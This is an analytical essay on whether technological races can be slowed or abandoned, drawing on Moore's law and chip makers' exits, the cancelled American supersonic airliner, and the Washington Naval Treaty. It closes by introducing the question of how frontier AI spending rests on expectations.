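His figures are hard to reconcile with a precise law. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled roughly every 22 months during the first decade, then about every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have raised that to about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

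The same two endpoints make Moore's own forecast look rather good. Going from 2,250 to 42 million transistors takes about 14.2 doublings, which over 29 years is one every 24.5 months. But this average makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Late in the period Intel began to put blocks of memory on its processor chips, and memory fits many more transistors into the same area, so the later counts don't measure the same thing as the earlier ones. In 1998 one version of Intel's Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory.

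Memory chips on their own improved more regularly, doubling in density about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Manufacturers also competed most directly on these chips to reach a common next step, with each generation holding four times as much data as the last. This is consistent with the idea that the target mattered most where firms were actually aiming at it, but memory is also the easiest kind of chip to improve steadily because its design repeats one small cell.

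Tuomi attributes the trend to innovations outside the industry that kept creating buyers for more complex chips. In the late 1960s manufacturers could make such chips but couldn't find products that needed them, until the calculator and computer memory came along. The personal computer renewed demand in the 1980s, and the internet did so in the 1990s. This explanation seems right, and it counts against the view that belief in Moore's law was enough to sustain it, since a supplier and a chip maker can both meet their shared deadline and still find no buyers for the chip.

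The stronger claim, that the expectation was not a driver at all, is hard to reconcile with Tuomi's own account of how chips were priced. In the early 1960s Noyce promised to sell Fairchild's chips for much less than they then cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. After he and Moore founded Intel, this became standard practice across the industry, which Tuomi describes as "continuously falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold. A firm that prices its chips this way loses money on them unless costs fall as forecast, so it has a reason to make them fall. Tuomi has shown that the industry did not follow a fixed exponential curve, but not that it would have moved as fast if its managers had expected slow progress.

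Walden Rhines, former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, has a different objection. According to Bits&Chips, he thinks the steady pace came from manufacturing experience. In most industries, manufacturers get more efficient as they make more of a product, and the cost of an electronic switch has fallen by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He considers this learning curve "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing. If he is right, the industry would have kept making switches cheaper even if nobody had read Moore's article.

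The formula does not, however, specify how fast costs fall over time. Suppose the cost falls by 30 per cent whenever cumulative production doubles. If doubling takes a year, the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, but if it takes two years, the annual fall is only about 16 per cent. The learning curve is the same in both cases. The pace depends on how fast firms build factories, which depends on what they expect to sell and what they expect their rivals to build. Bits&Chips suggests that Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have made computing exponentially cheaper, but adds that the pace might depend on the society.

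If costs fall and output grows at steady rates over time, cost plotted against total output on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, whatever caused the fall. Rhines's straight line could therefore appear if experience lowered costs, or if something else lowered them on a regular schedule and the lower prices attracted buyers. Noyce's pricing suggests that both happened. He cut the price because he expected costs to fall, the low price brought in orders, and filling them gave Fairchild the experience that lowered its costs.

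The learning curve is a good explanation of why switches became cheaper, but it doesn't explain the pace well. It also gives firms another reason to keep up, because a manufacturer that skips a generation misses the experience its rivals are gaining.

### Leaving the leading edge

Some executives did leave, and Moore was one of the first, so executives seem less locked in than Mody suggests.

Intel had been a technical leader in memory chips for 15 years when the market collapsed in 1984 and 1985. It had just developed a one-megabit chip, the next step on the curve. To make enough of them to matter, it would have had to spend about $400 million on new facilities when nobody in the business was making money. Moore recalled that the decision not to spend it was "very easy", and that Intel left the memory market altogether as a result. Other firms continued to develop higher-capacity memory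 chips while Intel kept making microprocessors.

GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other firms' designs, made a similar decision on 27 August 2018. It put the "7-nanometre" generation it had been preparing "on hold indefinitely" (GlobalFoundries, 2018) and gave up its research on the 5- and 3-nanometre generations that were to follow. Smaller numbers mean newer generations, but the numbers are not comparable between companies. Intel's "10-nanometre" process was roughly equivalent to other companies' 7-nanometre processes.

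GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gary Patton, said in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) that technical problems played no part in the decision to stop. The problem was scale, because the company had only one leading-edge factory, which could start 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. Developing each new generation costs billions of dollars, which a manufacturer has to recover from the wafers it sells. If development cost $3 billion, for example, and the factory ran at full capacity for three years, it would produce 2.16 million wafers, and each would have to bring in about $1,390 to cover development alone. A rival with three times the capacity would need only about $460 per wafer.

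A second factory or an extension, plus another generation or two, would have cost $10 billion to $15 billion more. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi investment company that owned GlobalFoundries, had already invested well over $20 billion in ten years and wanted a profit.

GlobalFoundries couldn't make 7-nanometre chips and stop there. Shilov and Cutress point out that customers would have asked what came next, and that a manufacturer can hardly expect them to design for a generation it says will be its last. Starting production would in practice have meant promising 5 nanometres and then 3, so the firm had to leave before the first sale to keep the cost of leaving low.

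When GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process, it cut 5 per cent of its staff and had to renegotiate agreements with AMD, its main customer, and with IBM. It had already installed at least one extreme-ultraviolet machine for the process, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*. But its owner no longer had to find $10 billion to $15 billion. The existing factory was already running at full capacity on 14-nanometre chips, and GlobalFoundries planned to develop more specialised versions of those. G. Dan Hutcheson, an industry analyst, thought the decision wise. These judgements were made at the time of the announcement, and the amount saved was only an estimate, but leaving does look cheaper for this firm than staying.

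GlobalFoundries' exit complicates the earlier account of sunk investment, in which an old plant kept its owner on the trend. Keeping up with Moore's law requires a new plant, or at least new machines, every few years, so the $20 billion GlobalFoundries had already spent couldn't keep it on the trend, and its old plant gave it a reason to leave. It also had every reason to expect its rivals to carry on, and because it couldn't match their volume, this expectation was, unusually, another reason to leave.

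Leading-edge production continued without GlobalFoundries. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had begun offering 7-nanometre production that year. AMD had designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC's process from the start, and after the announcement it said it would concentrate its 7-nanometre work there. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained at the leading edge. Unlike the other two, TSMC did not compete with any of its potential customers, and Hutcheson was sure it would take advantage of this.

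Departures weakened the trend in the coordination game, but they have had the opposite effect in chip making. When a manufacturer drops out, its customers move to the remaining firms, which can then spread their costs over more wafers. GlobalFoundries controlled its own decision to drop out, but that decision made staying a little more attractive for TSMC.

### What slowed the trend

But the pace has slowed. When GlobalFoundries left, Intel had just postponed its next generation until 2019, which IEEE Spectrum counted as a five-year gap between generations. TSMC's intervals have been shorter, but they have also grown, from about two years to two and a half and then three. It began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, at 5 nanometres in 2020, at 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and at 2 nanometres at the end of 2025.

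Physical limits put some of the trend outside anyone's control. Tuomi cites a calculation from 2000 that if transistors kept shrinking at the old rate, each would have less than one electron available for switching by 2020. The 2001 roadmap warned that most known techniques would approach their limits within 10 to 15 years.

Moore expected money to run out first, and the rising price of factories supports his view. In 2002 Intel announced a factory in Ireland that would cost $2 billion. In 2018 Shilov and Cutress put the cost of a leading-edge factory at more than $10 billion, or more than $20 billion for a very large one. The factories differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the price had been doubling every five to seven years. Customers also paid more, because each new generation of chips costs more to design. Tom Caulfield, who ran GlobalFoundries, said that most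 customers now wanted to get more use out of each generation before moving to the next.

The industry ended its international roadmap in 2016. Suppliers needed it less by then because only a handful of chip makers still wanted the newest equipment, and a supplier could ask each of them for its plans. TSMC brought all four generations from 7 to 2 nanometres into mass production after the roadmap ended. The roadmap was therefore no longer necessary to the trend, if it ever had been, although the remaining firms may have found it easier to let their dates slip without it.

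Nobody seems to have chosen the slower pace. Intel wanted to keep to its schedule but failed. Mubadala decided not to spend another $10 billion, and many customers decided that their present chips would do for a few more years. They were looking after their own budgets and had no view on how fast the whole field should move. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency did have such a view, and in 2018 it was spending $1.5 billion on a programme to make chips cheaper to design and to keep older generations improving, hoping to reverse the trend that Caulfield described.

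## The American supersonic airliner, abandoned in 1971

The American supersonic airliner is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that leaving a trend harms those who leave. Congress stopped paying for it in March 1971, although two foreign rivals were already flying prototypes and President Nixon had called the aircraft essential to American leadership in aviation. Most of the predicted losses never came, and the long rise in airliner speeds ended.

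Airliner speeds had been rising since the 1920s. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised about twice as fast as the Ford Tri-Motor, according to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, and the big postwar piston airliners nearly doubled the speed again. The Comet, the first jet airliner, was nearly 50 per cent faster than those and passed 500 miles an hour. Another increase of that size would have taken airliners beyond the speed of sound, about 670 miles an hour at cruising height. Military jets were already flying faster than that. The aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force saw a supersonic airliner as "the next inevitable advance", in the words of *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s.

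Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together, the Concorde. Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes in June 1963, and President Kennedy announced a faster American aircraft the next day. The Soviet Union began work on its own, the Tu-144, a month later. American officials seem to have realised that the technology was premature and might make flying less economical, but *The Supersonic Transport* reports that they saw no way to escape international competition.

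### The supporters' case

Supporters appealed to all three reasons for staying with a trend: expectations, competition and money already spent.

In *The SST and the Good Earth* (1970), the programme's director, William Magruder, forecast sales of 500 aircraft, even if the sonic boom kept them from flying at full speed over land. He suspected that this was too low, because forecasters had underestimated the market for ordinary jets. Developing two prototypes would cost about $1.3 billion, of which the government would pay 78 per cent. A royalty on each aircraft would repay the government after 300 sales and bring in another $1 billion by the 500th. In September 1969, Nixon had told reporters, "The supersonic transport is going to be built," and said the question was whether people would fly in American or foreign ones (American Presidency Project transcript).

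Magruder predicted that once Air France and Britain's BOAC put Concordes into service, American airlines would have to buy them too. A forecast in American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* put the resulting damage to the trade balance at about $16 billion. Magruder also feared that airlines that bought Concorde might buy their subsonic jets from European firms as well, since buying from one manufacturer saves on training and spare parts. He estimated that without a supersonic airliner the American industry would lose 28 per cent of its jobs by the end of 1979, or 46 per cent if it lost subsonic sales too.

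On the money already spent, Magruder told his audience that the programme was "half way" to its objective. The sensible version of this argument is that a government that has paid for half of something can get all of it by paying for the other half. But half-finished prototypes, unlike an old plant, earned nothing, and even finished ones would have earned nothing until somebody paid for a production line and airlines bought the aircraft it produced.

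### Doubts inside the government

From the start, the government had reasons to doubt that dropping out would do much harm. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. A 1964 State Department memorandum, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, argued that a superior American aircraft could arrive two or three years after Concorde and still capture most of the world market. If that was right, even a long pause would have given up little of the market.

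Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969. A panel in the first found that the foreign competition that had motivated the programme was not materialising, because Concorde would probably be too noisy and too expensive to run. The second, under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon's administration tried to keep both reports confidential, and he went ahead with the programme.

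Fear of Concorde therefore can't fully explain why the programme survived until then. *The Supersonic Transport* describes an informal alliance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aircraft's contractor Boeing, and the two senators from Boeing's home state, who chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars. After a vote in 1967, one of the senators, Warren Magnuson, boasted that he could have had half of the 19 opposing votes if he had needed them. The alliance's members had their own reasons to continue whatever the British and French did, though in public they could talk about foreign rivals.

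### Boom, noise and cost

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground beneath its whole route, and people hear it as an explosion. Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds whose boom would stay below 1.5 pounds per square foot in cruise. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery was too heavy. By the time Boeing had replaced that design, the aircraft weighed 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom had risen to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder at close range.

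The FAA had already tested weaker booms on the public. In 1964 it subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average pressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained, and at the end only 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with such booms. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in his spare time. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create.

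Opponents also attacked the noise at airports. Garwin told Congress that one of these aircraft would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Magruder called such comparisons "scientific mischief", since people would find the noise only about three and a half times as annoying as a jumbo jet's. Their figures are compatible, because Garwin was comparing the sound energy of 125 decibels with that of 108. The difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times the energy, but listeners perceive each increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling in loudness.

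They disagreed much more about the upper atmosphere. Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, warned that 500 supersonic airliners could eventually raise the water content of the air at their cruising height by 50 to 100 per cent and might damage the ozone layer. Magruder expected the water content to rise from 3 parts per million to 3.1, or about 3 per cent.

The project also faced economic objections. The aircraft would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against it. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes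 that noise and pollution made the aircraft a national issue, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

### How Congress ended the funding

Congress had approved the money in 1969 by the usual wide margin. The majority then disappeared within about a year, as the votes show.

| Date | Chamber | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | Approve funding | 176–172 |
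| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Reject funding | 52–41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Delete $134 million | 217–204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Refuse to restore the money | 51–46 |
| 12 May 1971 | House | Revive the programme | 201–195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike out $85.3 million for the revival | 58–37 |

The House figure for March comes from the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote*, while The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* gives 215 to 204. The results for the March Senate vote, the revival in the House and the final Senate vote come from separate records in the roll-call database Voteview.

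In 1970, an election year, environmental groups in many states made candidates say where they stood on the aircraft. Some senators may have opposed it because they assumed it would survive, as it had every earlier attempt to stop it. Belief in inevitability kept many critics of missile accuracy quiet, but here it may have made opposition look harmless to politicians who would not have wanted to cast the deciding vote.

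The outcome was still close. Before the March vote in the Senate, supporters counted 47 votes for the aircraft and 49 against, with two senators wavering, according to TIME's *How the SST Died*. The vice president was ready to break the tie if both senators voted for the aircraft.

Congress stopped the supersonic airliner without banning it, by letting its funding lapse. The Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) explains that a stopgap law funded the whole transport department only until the end of March 1971, and that the next law extended the funding to June but left out the aircraft. When the House reversed itself in May and supported the aircraft, the Senate could still block it, because funding needed a majority in both chambers. The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, as The Press reported in *S.S.T.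 Vote* (1971).

### The predicted cost and the actual cost

Unlike the five imaginary firms, which knew exactly what they would lose by leaving, Congress had only forecasts. An actor decides whether to leave based on what it expects to lose, but its actual loss is how much worse off it ends up than if it had stayed. On the day of the Senate vote, Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, called the decision a "severe blow" to aerospace workers and to America's leading position in the industry.

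Concorde entered service in January 1976 with two state-owned airlines, Air France and British Airways (BOAC's successor). Magruder had expected American airlines to follow at that point, but none bought one. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with those two state-owned airlines. A Concorde cost about twice as much to operate as a 747 and carried about a quarter as many passengers, and higher oil prices after 1973 increased its disadvantage. The Tu-144 was even less successful.

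After the American airliner was abandoned, Concorde had no serious rival for Western airlines, yet it sold hardly any aircraft. Leaving therefore does not seem to have handed the remaining rivals a rich market, as it would have in a prisoner's dilemma. Magruder's figures suggest how much the United States could have lost by staying. The government's share of the development cost was about $1 billion, to be repaid over 300 sales at about $3.4 million per aircraft. If the American airliner had sold only as many as Concorde, the government would have recovered about $47 million, less than 5 per cent of its money.

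American aircraft makers did suffer, but mostly for reasons other than the cancellation. HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to it, but Boeing had already shrunk from 101,500 employees in 1968 to 55,000 in June 1970, while the programme was still running. Its subsonic business recovered, and it eventually built 1,574 of its 747s. As Magruder predicted, European manufacturers became serious rivals, and Airbus became Boeing's main competitor. But Airbus did so with subsonic aircraft, and almost no airline had a Concorde to fly alongside them.

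Congress was also somewhat lucky, since nobody in March 1971 could have counted on the oil crisis. The United States then helped limit the damage from its own withdrawal in 1973, when the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land and so closed the country's internal routes to Concorde. That ban can't explain the whole failure, because Magruder's forecast of 500 sales had assumed such a restriction.

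Britain had a better reason than the United States to fear abandoning its supersonic airliner. The British government came to regret the cost of Concorde, but its treaty with France had no exit clause, and withdrawing could have meant paying hundreds of millions in damages.

### The power of the main funder

The vote ended the American supersonic airliner because Congress was paying for most of it and nobody else wanted to. Boeing had developed the 747 with its own money, expecting airlines to buy it, but objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of the supersonic aircraft. Airlines had reserved 122 of them, but a reservation was a much smaller commitment than a purchase. If private demand had been strong, Boeing or its investors could have replaced the government's money, and the project would have survived the loss of its subsidy. Congress had so much power over the programme partly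 because it was a poor investment.

Even then, Congress could stop only the American program. Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on, and their aircraft entered service years after the American one was cancelled. Supersonic flight didn't spread because it cost too much, which would have been true even if Congress had voted the other way. The case shows that a main funder can control its own conduct and that a feared penalty may turn out to be small. It is much weaker evidence that one actor can halt a trend, because few airlines wanted supersonic aircraft from anybody, whereas GlobalFoundries' customers still wanted leading-edge chips and bought them elsewhere.

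### Civil supersonic flight in 2026

No supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since Concorde retired in 2003, but in July 2026 the FAA proposed to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. According to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), the proposal would limit any boom that reaches the ground to 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of what Boeing's aircraft would have produced in cruise. Pilots could meet this limit by choosing speeds and altitudes at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. Boom Supersonic, a private company, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

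RTTNews reported in *FAA Sets Noise-based Certification Standard For Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) that the FAA still has to propose limits on take-off and landing noise and hopes to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. Quieter flights over land would open routes that Concorde never had, but manufacturers would still have to find airlines willing to pay for the extra speed.

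## The Washington Naval Treaty and its limits on battleships

Unlike the supersonic airliner, the battleship had buyers who badly wanted it. Governments competed hard to build battleships in the early twentieth century, but in 1922 five of those governments agreed to stop. Ten years earlier, Britain and Germany had failed to agree on much weaker limits.

### The naval holiday that Germany refused

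In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, including Britain's own, so Germany now had far fewer modern ships to catch up with. According to the historian Maurer (2014), Britain launched 29 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) from 1908 to 1912, and Germany 17. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled, and Britain's rose by over 40 per cent.

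If Britain had stopped alone while Germany kept launching ships at the same rate, the 12-ship lead Britain gained in those years would have lasted about four more years. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy from October 1911, thought losing naval superiority would mean losing a war. If Germany had stopped alone, it would have fallen further behind unless Britain slowed down too.

In March 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Britain would build two extra ships for every one Germany added to its programme, but would also make cuts if Germany did. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He repeated his offer of a "naval holiday" in March and October 1913, this time proposing that Germany drop two ships and Britain four. The October version would have saved Germany £6 million and Britain £12 million over three years.

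These terms would have left Germany closer to Britain than if both had built as planned, because Britain would have given up two more ships than Germany each time. Germany still refused, so fear of falling behind can't have been the whole reason. Kaiser Wilhelm II and his navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, saw a large fleet as Germany's way to become a world power. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would prefer that they all stop, but these two men apparently did not. Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee in February 1914 that Germany would reject even a formal offer.

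Other Germans might have accepted. A treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than agree to more naval spending, and the Social Democrats, who opposed it, had just become the largest party in parliament. The chancellor was willing to trade battleships for better relations with Britain, though the government wanted a political understanding first. The Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported that some German newspapers objected on more practical grounds, arguing that British shipyards could use a pause to clear their backlog, while German yards were short of work and would have to close.

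Maurer thinks Churchill meant his offer seriously, but a refusal also helped Churchill persuade his own Liberal party to pay for more battleships. In May 1914 Churchill admitted to colleagues that he expected no agreement. He still wanted to visit Germany that summer to talk to Tirpitz about the holiday and a system of mutual inspections, but the foreign secretary and the prime minister stopped him. War broke out within weeks of the planned visit.

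### What the five governments signed

By 1921 Germany had lost its fleet, and the United States, Britain and Japan were starting another naval race. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington that November by offering to scrap 15 unfinished capital ships. According to the speeches in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the United States had already spent over $330 million on its new ships, and some were more than 80 per cent complete. Hughes said that no naval power "should be expected to make these sacrifices alone", and listed the ships that Britain and Japan would have to give up in return.

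Three months later the three governments signed a treaty with France and Italy. The tonnage limits below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and the ship counts come from the scrapping tables in the British government's copy (FCDO, 1924).

| Signatory | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Existing ships to scrap at once | Unfinished ships to give up |
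|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

Britain's four unfinished ships include some that it had only projected. Japan also dropped eight ships that it had planned but not begun.

The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The signatories agreed to start no capital ships for ten years from November 1921, except for two in Britain and a few replacements in France and Italy. The United States could finish two of the 15 it was building. After the pause, a government could generally replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. The treaty also required scrapping to be hard to reverse. Within six months of the treaty's coming into force, owners had to make each condemned ship unfit for war by removing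 its guns and other essential equipment, and within 18 months they had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target.

### What Japan gave up and gained

Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, but its fleet would have been only about half the size if both countries had finished every ship they were building and still scrapped the same old ones. The United States would have added 618,000 tons, according to The Spectator, to the 500,650 tons that the treaty let it keep. Japan would have added about 255,300 tons to its 301,320.

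| | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's fleet as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both finish their ships | 1,118,650 | 556,620 | 50% |
| Fleets kept under the treaty | 525,850 | 301,320 | 57% |
| Treaty limits | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |

By giving up six unfinished ships, Japan cut its deficit with the United States from about 562,000 tons to about 225,000. This excludes eight ships that Japan had only planned, which would have brought its tonnage much closer to the American total if Japan could have paid for them and the United States had started no more.

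Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, did not expect to win a naval race against a much larger industrial economy. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that an agreement limiting Japan's fleet would also reduce America's. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought instead that the same industrial gap meant Japan needed at least 70 per cent of the American fleet before a war began, because the United States could build faster once it did.

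The treaty's rules on bases also gave Japan some protection. The United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt, but both are thousands of kilometres from Japan. Japan accepted similar limits on its own outlying islands.

### Why the governments could agree in 1922

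All the signatories were under pressure to save money after the war. The American public disliked large peacetime military budgets, and the U.S. Navy's history of the period describes similar feeling in Britain, France and Italy. Congress had already turned against the expansion that President Wilson proposed in 1919, so it might never have funded the completion of all 15 ships. If so, Hughes gave up less than his figures suggest. German taxpayers had also resented naval spending before the war, but the Kaiser was unelected.

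Hughes was also willing to write off money that his government had already spent. This was hard because a ship that is 80 per cent complete can be finished for a fifth of its price, and many of the American ships were now cheap to finish. Hughes argued that finishing them would lead other governments to build ships to match, so the United States would also have to pay for another round of the race. Churchill had asked for much less. His proposed naval holiday covered only ships that nobody had started, so money already spent on battleships can't explain why it failed.

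Having few parties made the talks easier, but the 1912 talks between Britain and Germany had involved only two. It mattered more that by 1921 no strong navy remained outside the agreement. Hughes invited the governments that "control in the main the armament of the world". A British-German pause in 1912 would have left France, Russia and Austria-Hungary free to keep building battleships.

The conference also dealt with the political disputes behind the naval race. Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans, and the four main Pacific powers promised to consult one another in a crisis. Nine governments signed a treaty on China. In earlier talks, Germany had wanted a political understanding before it would limit its fleet, while Britain had wanted the limits first. The delegates in Washington negotiated both at the same time.

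### Counting ships

The treaty had no inspectors or penalties. Each government only had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and when it finished, and give the ship's weight and main dimensions. This worked reasonably well for battleships because a hull some 200 metres long sat in a shipyard for years, where attachés and journalists could learn of it.

If a battleship takes three years to build and rivals notice it after six months, they have two and a half years to respond before it is ready to fight. A country that broke the treaty would pay for a ship and gain hardly any lead, and the others would start building again. The likely return of the arms race therefore served as a penalty for cheating.

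Countries could count each other's warships without learning how much they weighed. Italy built its *Zara*-class cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit for such ships. After the treaty lapsed, Japan used screens to hide the construction of the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons, and the Americans did not learn its true size until much later.

Hughes did not try to limit aircraft. He explained in his proposal that navies could readily adapt some types of commercial aircraft for military use, so a limit was not workable. A government that wanted to count possible warplanes would have had to count civil aircraft too and guess how their owners intended to use them.

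### The race in cruisers

Governments could count cruisers, but they could not agree on how many each should have. Hughes had proposed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, as well as totals for submarines. Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its empire, and France refused to give up submarines. The delegates settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, without limiting how many a country could build.

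Navies promptly built up to those limits. The delegates had meant them as a maximum, but they became the standard design, and the United States, Britain and Japan were soon competing in "treaty cruisers". A conference in 1927 failed to stop the competition. In 1930 the three countries agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy stayed out of those limits. All five countries extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

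The cruisers offset only part of the cut in battleships. The London treaty allowed the United States 180,000 tons of cruisers with 8-inch guns, about a third of the roughly 553,000 tons of capital ships it had given up in 1922. A competition that moves elsewhere may well be smaller than the original.

But development may also move towards something more important. The Washington treaty let each government convert two hulls due for scrapping into aircraft carriers, and the Americans and Japanese both did so. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941. Admirals in 1922 still thought of carriers as helpers for the battle fleet, and the treaty classed existing ones as "experimental". Navies would have developed carriers anyway, but the treaty gave them large hulls they could no longer use as battleships or battlecruisers.

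### How the limits ended

Japanese naval officers had always resented the 60 per cent ratio, and in the 1930s they gained more influence over their government. Any signatory could end the treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave it in December 1934. It then demanded equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it, and walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, American and British leaders were confident that they could win a new naval arms race and did not raise the alarm.

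Germany, which had signed none of these treaties, was also rearming. In 1935 Britain made a separate agreement that let Germany build well beyond the limits imposed after the war. When Britain objected that France had begun more battleships than it was allowed, the French replied that Britain had set aside treaty obligations first.

Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936, promising to share information about new ships, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* records. Without Japan, the treaty had little effect. The Washington limits lapsed on 31 December, and Britain laid down two battleships the next day.

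### Whether the treaty worked

Historians disagree about the treaty partly because they expect different things of it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the conference "but a truce" in the contest for the Pacific. The Diplomat's *100 Years on From World War I* (2018) largely agrees but argues that a truce was enough, because the treaty managed competition for a time and made war less likely. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*, which reviews the naval historian John Jordan's more favourable account, also calls it unfair to blame an agreement about ship tonnages for failing to prevent the Second World War.

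Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, wrote in his memoirs that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented construction in the following years (quoted in Krepon 2012). Even in 1936, the United States did not plan to reach the permitted strength until 1942. A limit probably does not restrain a government that has no plans to reach it soon, so Stimson seems right about American shipbuilding in the early 1930s.

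His argument is much weaker for 1922. The United States was building 15 capital ships, and it finished only two of them. Congress might have cancelled some of the others even without the treaty, but Britain and Japan would have had less reason to cancel theirs if the Americans had only run short of money and could resume building at any time. The treaty very probably reduced the number of battleships, but its effect on the risk of war is much harder to establish.

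### Conditions for a later agreement

Britain and Germany in 1912, the Washington signatories in 1922 and Japan in 1934 faced similar conditions. Rivals could count each other's ships, governments felt pressure to save money, and only a few of them had to agree. The clearest difference was in how the weaker navy's leaders viewed the race. Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan would do worse by racing than by accepting second or third place. Tirpitz did not think this was true of Germany, and by 1934 Japan's leaders no longer thought it was true of Japan.

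A pause tends to preserve the existing ranking, so the countries or firms behind the leader would join a later agreement only if they preferred that ranking to the likely result of racing. The leader can offer them better terms, as Hughes did by scrapping ships that would have widened America's lead, but it can't do much about a rival that wants first place and thinks it can get there. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) compares the treaty with present-day nuclear arms. It concludes, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tripartite Arms Control*, that the 1930s are now the better guide because the domestic politics that produced agreement in Washington no longer hold.

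Detection would have to come early enough for the other parties to respond, but it would not necessarily depend on counting large objects in plain sight. A proposal for American and Soviet naval cuts, published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1991), relied on modern intelligence technology and intrusive inspections. These methods can check things that an attaché could not see from the harbour, but the parties have to agree to inspectors, and Churchill never had the chance to ask Tirpitz for that agreement.

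The parties would also have to decide what to leave out, and expect competition to move to whatever they omitted. They could include every close substitute and risk never agreeing, or start with what they can agree on and return to the rest later, as the naval powers did with cruisers after eight years. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments for this purpose. The parties to a later agreement might need to meet again much sooner if its subject changed faster than battleships did.

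## How far spending on frontier AI rests on expectations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies pay for most of its development. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use more and more computing power to train new models, while the largest technology companies build the data centres. Like chip makers under Moore's law, these companies spend money years before the sales they expect will repay it.

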